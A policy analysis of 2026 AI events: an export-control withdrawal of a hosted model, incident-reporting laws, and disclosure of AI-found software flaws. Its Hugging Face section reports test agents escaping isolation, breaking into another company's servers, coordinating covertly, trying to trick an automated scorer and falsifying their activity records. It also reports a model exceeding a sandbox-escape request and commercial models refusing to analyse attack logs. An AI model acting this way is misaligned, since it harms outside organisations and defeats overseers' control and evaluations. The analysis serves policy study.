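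The order therefore seems to depend on treating access as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology is not a release of it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export-control law, a bill that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

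The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can copy much of a model's ability through its answers, access looks more like a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where a skilled person can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. The analogy is useful, but distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

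On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether the government had held other models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

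Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, and a ruling might have settled some of this. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. BIS can still send another company the same kind of letter, and that company would have no ruling from this case to rely on.

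### What attackers and defenders lost

The withdrawal probably hindered attackers very little. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and it already passed risky security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. An attacker who had used Amazon's bypass could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7.

An example with invented numbers, using the formula from the first section, illustrates the scale of these effects. Suppose 2% of attempted intrusions relied on Fable 5, the withdrawal blocked all of them, and 90% of the blocked attackers switched to another model. The withdrawal would prevent one intrusion in 500. But if defenders also fixed flaws a little more slowly without the models, and an attempt's chance of success rose from 5% to 5.05%, that would add about one intrusion for every 100, five times as many as the withdrawal prevented.

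A test of an open-weight model a few weeks later suggests that Mythos 5 was harder to replace. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2.7, on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 did better against weaker defences. It completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company, in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had again turned off the closed models' safeguards.

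Mythos 5 could therefore have been very useful to a spy who wanted to break into well-maintained software, but a criminal looking for hospitals that had missed an update had less need of it. The order would have prevented intrusions mainly if a foreign intelligence service had been about to get Mythos 5 through a partner, and the government has published no evidence that this was happening. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argued that if intelligence agencies had such evidence, the government should have released some of it.

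American defenders lost access suddenly. The signatories of the open letter, who included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), said the order had taken the best models away from defenders. This complaint partly conflicts with their argument that other models were just as useful to attackers, because many defenders could also switch if switching were easy. But a company that has built a model into its daily work can't always replace it overnight, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop mid-task. The members of Glasswing probably lost the most, because Mythos 5 refused less security work than the models still on sale.

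Defenders abroad waited longer, because the 26 June list restored Mythos 5 only to American institutions. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries without leading AI developers negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup. A hospital group in France could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no American official could switch it off. Judging by the Kimi K3 results, it would probably be a weaker tool, and China could also stop its companies from releasing future versions.

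Nobody has published a measure of the withdrawal's effect on intrusions. Because Mythos 5 returned in stages, researchers could estimate part of the effect by comparing how quickly American members of Glasswing fixed serious flaws after 26 June with how quickly foreign members did so while they waited for access. They would have to adjust for differences between the two groups that existed before the order, and Anthropic would have to share data about its members. The comparison would show whether losing the model slowed defenders. Measuring the effect on attackers would be harder, since many could have moved to other models within hours.

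### Emergency powers and proposed laws

An emergency power is most useful when a provider and the government disagree and every hour matters. Suppose someone published a bypass that unlocked all of Mythos 5's hacking ability in Fable 5. Millions of people could use it before Congress held a hearing, and the provider might hesitate to switch off a product that earns a lot of money. A private letter also lets the government act without publicizing the weakness. This kind of order suits hosted models because the provider can withdraw them in hours and restore them later.

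Some features of the June case support such a power. When officials first saw Amazon's report, they could not know whether a bypass that worked on easy tasks would also work on dangerous ones. Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards within three weeks of the order, and it might have moved more slowly without it.

But Lutnick used the power without publishing a standard for when he would use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so some observers suspected that the government was punishing the company. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test. A power like this could also discourage companies from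 reporting bypasses, if they expected that reporting a minor one would shut down a product they use.

BIS could make its approach more predictable under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control that applies to every model with those features. BIS would then treat companies more equally, although the control would not settle whether remote access is an export.

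Congress could instead create a power designed for hosted models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in an essay days before the June order. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

The company's own draft bill, which leaked in October, set a much higher bar. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a power that would apply earlier, letting the government block risky training. It also proposed requiring risk assessments and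 outside tests.

| Power to block | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use the model | No published standard | Commerce secretary |
| Amodei's June essay | Unacceptable risk from releasing the model | Outside assessment | Government |
| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government must convince a court | Court |
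| Amodei's November proposals | Risky training | Risk assessments and outside tests | Government |

The June order would almost certainly have failed the test in the October draft, because a bypass that gives users what other models already offer does not create an imminent catastrophe. The draft would therefore have protected both defenders' access to Fable 5 and Anthropic's business.

The same test would do little about ordinary crime. Suppose a new model helped criminals break into an extra 200 small hospitals and clinics a year. The total harm would be large, but the government might struggle to show a court that any one break-in was catastrophic or imminent. A lower standard, such as a large expected increase in intrusions compared with what attackers can already do, would cover that case. It would also require the kind of estimate that SaferAI tries to make with its risk models.

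A law could set a low standard for a short emergency order and a higher one for extending it. For example, officials could suspend a model for seven days on reasonable suspicion, and the order would then lapse unless an independent tester showed that the bypass gave attackers more help than public models did. Under this rule, the June order would have expired on 19 June unless the tester's findings differed from Anthropic's. If the law also exempted defenders whom the government had already vetted, many of Glasswing's members could have kept using Mythos 5 throughout.

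## The Hugging Face breach and the duty to report AI incidents

The June export-control order limited who could use a model, but limits on customers made no difference to an intrusion in July 2026 that began inside a developer's own test. On 16 July Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent system had broken into its production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some of the company's internal datasets and several of its credentials, and that the company did not know which model the agent system used. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

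OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that block hacking. It had also cut off the agents' internet access, leaving them only an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and got online through it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records, so Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 logged events in hours.

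OpenAI first described the attack as a search for the test's answers. But after six days at OpenAI on behalf of the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were mainly looking for information about the automated scorer that would help them trick it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

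Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models had gone rogue, as much of the news coverage did, because that shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They also argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how companies run and contain them. A duty to isolate tests would have applied here even though one of the two models was never going to be released.

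### Signs before the breach

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks. Around 26 May an internal team noticed that agents in a training run were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

The package service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and told its maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents got online again through a different flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that the agents were working together.

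OpenAI also failed to recognise its own agents in Hugging Face's announcement. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later another alert showed agents taking over more of OpenAI's research network. While investigating that alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

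### Other escapes from test environments

A day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company had paused that model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further and built a multistep process to reach the wider internet.

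Woodward and Rogoyski note that Meta disclosed in early August that its AI had hacked another company. Anthropic had also reported agents entering outside organisations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, California's reporting law covered none of these intrusions.

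### Did the law require a report?

Three US states have passed laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) that require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Only SB 53 was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three laws define the term the same way, with four categories of incident.

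Three of the categories apply only after harm has occurred. One covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and another covers loss of control with the same result. The third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so none of the three applies. They also would not cover a foreign spy service stealing a model without hurting anyone, even though it could then run the model without safeguards.

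The last category requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The conduct must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents' conduct counted as deception. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. That might be deception, but they might also simply have used every means available, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The agents' written reasoning showed that they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people.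 A court could still treat the scorer as part of OpenAI's monitoring, so the case for deception is stronger than it was in July.

KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on set tasks inside a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. It also avoids the odd result that a developer could escape reporting almost anything by calling it a test.

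Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. A break-in with limited losses is far less serious than 50 deaths, and most improvements in a model's ability increase risk to some extent. The best argument that the incident meets the requirement is that the statutes list cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control as catastrophic risks, and both happened here on a small scale. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it implied that the abilities its models had shown in tests also applied in real-world settings. But the laws do not specify how large an increase is "material", and a company will probably choose a reading that does not require it to report.

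California's officials agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation of the breach, so the state may still reach a different conclusion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits of developers' safety practices. Those audits might have found the weak isolation, but only if the auditors had looked at test environments.

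The exclusion for evaluations applies more clearly to the April test of Mythos, because the researcher had asked the model to break out, although the model then did more than it was asked to do.

### What a report must contain, and who gets it

| Rule | In force | Deadline | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
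| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Date, why it qualifies, short description; the form also asks about internal use |
| EU code of practice | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Chain of events, harm, response and cause, with later updates |

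In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and, in New York and Illinois, up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

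The event that starts the reporting period may matter as much as the period's length. California counts from when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that has not recognised one can argue that the period never began. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts from when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's rule is similar, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under that wording, a regulator could ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the alert, regardless of what OpenAI's on-call staff concluded on 27 June.

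The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. They must then send updates, followed by a final report after they resolve the incident. The code lists cyberattacks and does not require deception, so it fits the Hugging Face breach better than the state laws do. But the European duties cover models on the European market, so they apply more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, than to the research model that caused most of the damage.

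Suppose a law had required a report of any serious failure to contain a model. The deadlines would have fallen as follows:

| What OpenAI's staff knew | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents were reaching the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: an alert led back to the hacking test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents controlled an internal service | 8 July | 20 July |
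| 20 July: evidence linked agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Reports of the first three events would have arrived in time under a 72-hour deadline, but only the May report would have under California's 15-day deadline. OpenAI voluntarily announced the breach on 21 July, sooner than any of the three state laws would have required.

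### What safety policies reveal about unreleased models

The same state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. It must cover cybersecurity for unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company, including models evading oversight. Readers can learn from it which hacking abilities a company considers dangerous and what it promises to do about them. But SB 53 sets no standard for the content. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

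Outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with its framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which could show whether a company is complying in its test environments as well as its products.

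Developers must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments, but only when they deploy it. OpenAI never planned to deploy the research model that led the attack, so no report would have been due. The only routine document that should cover the model is a confidential summary of risks from internal use, which large developers send to the state every three months or on another schedule they set. A quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the breach. The summary also covers only catastrophic risks, so a company that considered its agents' messages a nuisance could have left them out.

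The public therefore learns about unreleased models mostly when a company chooses to disclose them. For example, OpenAI warned in August about Astra's hacking ability. It also said it had paused some internal work on the model until security improved, Fortune reported. The disclosure gave defenders early notice, but a competitor with an equally capable model could have said nothing.

### From a report to a prevented intrusion

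A report about one incident can prevent another if it reaches someone who closes the same security gap in time. The clearest example is from May, when agents used Hugging Face users' login details that had been exposed on the internet. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but agents also began that attack with exposed login details. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face in late May, the platform could have spent June finding and cancelling exposed credentials. The agents might then have failed in July, or they might have found another way in, as they did after OpenAI's repairs on 5 July.

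State officials who received a report in May would not have had to pass it on. SB 53 lets them send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security, but it does not require them to warn companies at risk, according to Counsel Stack's text of the law. California takes the reports through its Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so they should at least reach people who deal with cyber threats.

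An authority with reports from both companies might also have connected the cases sooner. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of its package service on 8 July, and Hugging Face had reported its intrusion when it detected it about a week later, the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence would have pointed to OpenAI as the source. Hugging Face had contained the attack by then, but OpenAI could have stopped its tests several days before agents took over more of OpenAI's network on 19 July. The reports would have needed more detail than the "short and plain statement" in the state laws, which need not include server names. Hugging Face did report the case to law enforcement, and according to The Decoder, it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

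A report can also lead a developer to repair its test environment, though the quality of the repair matters. After 5 July, OpenAI fixed the known flaw and resumed testing within two days. After 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package service from that environment and initially cut tests off from all outside networks. It later stopped all work on the research model. An outside reviewer in early July might have asked why OpenAI was resuming tests before finding out how the agents had got so far, a question its own responders apparently did not press. Other developers could learn from the case even if they use different software, because any service that many agents share may let them communicate.

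Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The announcement may have prompted them to search their records, but the timing alone does not prove it.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The act would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models. In September, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Neither the act nor the pact would prevent an intrusion until developers changed how they run their tests.

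No published evidence shows that a report under any of these laws has prevented an intrusion. Outsiders would struggle to find out if one had, because California and Illinois exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029, all with anonymised and combined figures. To measure the reports' effect, an agency would need to record whom it warned, how many of those warned had the same weakness and how many fixed it before anyone exploited it.

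The best-documented benefits so far came from voluntary notices. OpenAI told the maker of the package service about the flaws its agents had found and helped it check the fixes, which protect other organisations that use the software. OpenAI also promised to notify the services where agents had entered users' accounts. These notices let others close real security gaps, but nobody knows whether an attacker would otherwise have exploited those gaps.

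### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on how much the government or the public could learn about risk from an event. Developers would have to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed. Deception and loss of control would still be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. The duty would therefore cover what OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and early July.

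OpenAI made a narrower proposal on 21 August. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, The Next Web reported. The July attack would clearly qualify. The takeover of OpenAI's package service, the last major warning before the breach, might not, because the service belonged to OpenAI. The law already defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it has been released, so the more useful part of the proposal is the coverage of security bypasses.

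*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a more demanding scheme before the breach, drawing on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents. A developer would first write a structured argument that its model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. A government agency could investigate the cause and require every relevant developer, not just the one that reported, to fix the same weakness.

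That last power addresses the largest gap in the state laws, which produce information but don't require anyone to act on it. Ortega's scheme covers only publicly deployed models, so it would not have applied to the research model. It would be fairly simple to extend the scheme by requiring developers to argue before each test that their agents could not reach the internet. The events of 26 May would have disproved that claim.

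Wider reporting triggers produce more reports, which take staff time to write and read. Suppose, using invented figures, that they lead to 200 reports a year and each takes 20 hours. If one report in 50 reveals a weakness that another developer shares, and half of those developers fix it before their agents exploit it, the rule would prevent two intrusions a year for 4,000 hours of work. That is 2,000 hours per intrusion, or about a week's work for 50 people. OpenAI's response in July probably took more, since it involved staff from across the company, outside lawyers and forensic experts.

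Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden of reporting by letting developers send a simple notice during an emergency and the details later, and combine less urgent events into periodic reports. But the July case is a reason not to leave every near miss for a quarterly summary, because only six days passed between OpenAI's discovery that agents had taken over the package service and the attack on Hugging Face. Developers should probably have to report a failure of isolation during a hacking test within 72 hours, even if the full explanation takes months.

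Confidentiality is harder to get right. An early report may describe a flaw that other organisations have not fixed, so publishing it could cause the intrusions that reporting is meant to prevent. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. But if one state office keeps a report to itself, nobody else is warned. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to share reports with federal agencies, allies and vulnerable companies. An agency could, for example, give Hugging Face a list of exposed accounts without revealing anything about the model that found them.

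Outside investigators need access too. Wijk and colleagues examined more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they agreed not to assess OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings. The period they studied also began a month after the first internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed. Investigators with legal powers could have asked why the company kept testing.

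A badly designed duty could also discourage the tests that reveal a model's hacking ability. If a developer must report only what its risk assessments find, it can avoid reports by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for testing and let companies submit some findings anonymously. The law could also tie the duty to what an agent does, such as entering a system without permission, rather than to a high test score. A developer could then test its most capable model with the safeguards off without having to report anything, as long as the model stayed isolated.

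## AI-found software flaws and the rules for disclosing them

Most flaws that well-meaning people find go through coordinated disclosure, as the flaws in OpenAI's package service did after the July breach. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, the flaw and fix are published, and users install the fix. Before they do, an attacker can learn of the flaw by finding it independently, hearing about it from a leak or working backwards from the published fix. AI speeds up finding flaws and analysing fixes much more than it speeds up installation.

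### The PHP crisis of October 2026

In late October, governments and companies rushed to install updates for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. PHP's developers had seen signs of one of them in 2024, while repairing a problem found by an outside audit. They suspected that an attacker could use it but did not know how. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that every possible fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking older code. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays several of the developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

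On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the underlying flaw that day, and the security firm Wiz did so on 24 August. Fixing it then became the Foundation's top priority.

The PHP project publishes source code, so most servers get a fix only after distributors such as Debian and Red Hat have built it into their own packages. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the PHP team gave distributors the fix early under an embargo, a promise to publish nothing before an agreed time. The team also briefed firewall companies, including Cloudflare, so that they could protect sites that were slow to update. This probably protected millions of sites, but any organisation told about the flaws in advance could have leaked them.

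| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the problem |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt to exploit it |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online, and Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October | Chainguard, a distributor, releases the fix more than six hours early; PHP releases it a day ahead of plan |
| 23 October | PHP warns of a further flaw and recommends a temporary workaround |
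| 19 November | PHP fixes seven critical flaws, one of which the October release had fixed incompletely |

Attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell four days before the fix, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker, in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026), thought that the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The difference matters for policy because reducing the number of people told about flaws under embargo would help against theft, but only a faster fix would help against independent discovery.

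Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of working attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up. Amazon's finding partly supports Lorenc's worry in hindsight, but the early release protected Chainguard's customers while putting everyone else at greater risk. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the Foundation complained that any attacker could study the fix while other users were still waiting for it.

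On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Arghire reported that large-scale attack activity began shortly after the release, yet there were few confirmed break-ins. A week later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and hit targets in four countries. More broadly, SC Media UK's headline was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Whittaker credits the embargo for the lack of mass attacks but also notes that the flaws were hard to exploit, so the case does not show how well an embargo would protect users from an easier attack.

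The follow-up fix was slower, arriving 27 days after the flaw became public on 23 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer, considered the flaw minor by comparison, and users could apply the workaround in the meantime. But a hospital whose staff had worked all night to install the October release needed another update within a month, because one of the October fixes was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

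### 100,000 flaws and what to fix first

The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

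If 1.4% of recorded flaws were exploited in both years, the number exploited has about doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026. The real 2026 figure is probably higher, because the count includes only detected attacks and attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in November.

The low share also means that a defender who treats every flaw as equally urgent wastes most of their effort. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's software contains 3,000 of this year's flaws, and attackers will exploit 42 of them (1.4%). The IT team can deal with 300 urgently and leaves the rest for routine updates. If it picks those 300 at random, it catches about 4 of the 42.

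Suppose that 1,500 of the flaws are rated "critical" or "high" severity and that these include 36 of the 42. Picking 300 of them at random would catch about 7. Suppose also that 400 of the flaws are on systems that outsiders can reach from the internet, and that these include 30 of the 42. Picking 300 of these at random would catch 22 or 23. The hospital would therefore do better to choose flaws by whether outsiders can reach them than by their severity rating.

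Severity ratings are even less useful when an AI model assigns them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. The maintainers rated 51.3% of them critical or high. Claude rated 91.5% that way, so its ratings barely help to rank the flaws.

Defenders waste the least effort when they work from a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, such as the one CISA keeps. But a flaw gets onto such a list only after an attack, so the list cannot protect the first victims. The hospital could sensibly fix listed flaws first, then serious flaws on systems exposed to the internet, and leave the rest to routine updates.

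Installing the fixes also takes less work than the raw totals suggest, because software makers bundle them. Microsoft's 1,400 October fixes came in a much smaller number of updates, and the hospital decided when to install each update. Each one could still disrupt a system that doctors were using.

### Fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software is the best public record of how many AI findings lead to fixes. As of 2 November, 217 entries had the status "fixed", according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without reaching that status. By these counts, about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers were fixed.

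Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date, 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the difference to what each side counted. Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has since released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. Only 217 of the 629 have the ledger status "fixed". The 12% figure better reflects how many of the flaws have a fix that users can install.

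The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, emphasised that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. Over the same period, Anthropic's wider count of fixes rose by 208, from 421 to 629. In May, 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) had a fix, according to a copy of the dashboard's text posted on Openwall (2026), a site for security software and discussion. The share with a fix doubled in just over five months.

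The backlog still tripled, from about 1,500 flaws to about 4,460. Since May, Anthropic has reported 21 flaws a day, while maintainers have fixed roughly three of its findings a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

Some of the backlog may not need fixing. Outside security firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases because they had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may include false alarms. At most 34% of the checked reports had been fixed, which assumes that all 629 fixes came from that group.

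The ledger also omits most of what Project Glasswing's members find in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified through the project. Anthropic wrote that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual. A company with paid engineers can probably fix its flaws faster than a volunteer project can, so the 12% may understate the scheme's overall effect. Outsiders cannot check this because the members do not publish a ledger.

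VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, about 6 would have been exploited. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the findings matter little to attackers. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers found them, as the disclosure rules intend. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

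### Four ways to regulate disclosure

Governments disagree about whether the state should hear of a flaw before there is a fix.

| Regime | Who tells whom | How fast | Who may have the details before a fix | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary coordinated disclosure | The finder tells the maker | No legal deadline; finders often publish after 45 or 90 days | Anyone the finder or maker briefs, usually under embargo | Normal practice in most countries |
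| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker tells a national response team and ENISA about flaws under attack | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report 14 days after a fix is available | The response teams and ENISA; affected users must get advice | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |
| China's 2021 rule | The maker tells the industry ministry about any flaw in its products | Two days | The ministry, the police and the national response centre | In force since September 2021 |
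| US clearinghouse | Companies may tell the government | None | The order sets no limit | Agencies had until 2 July 2026 to form it |

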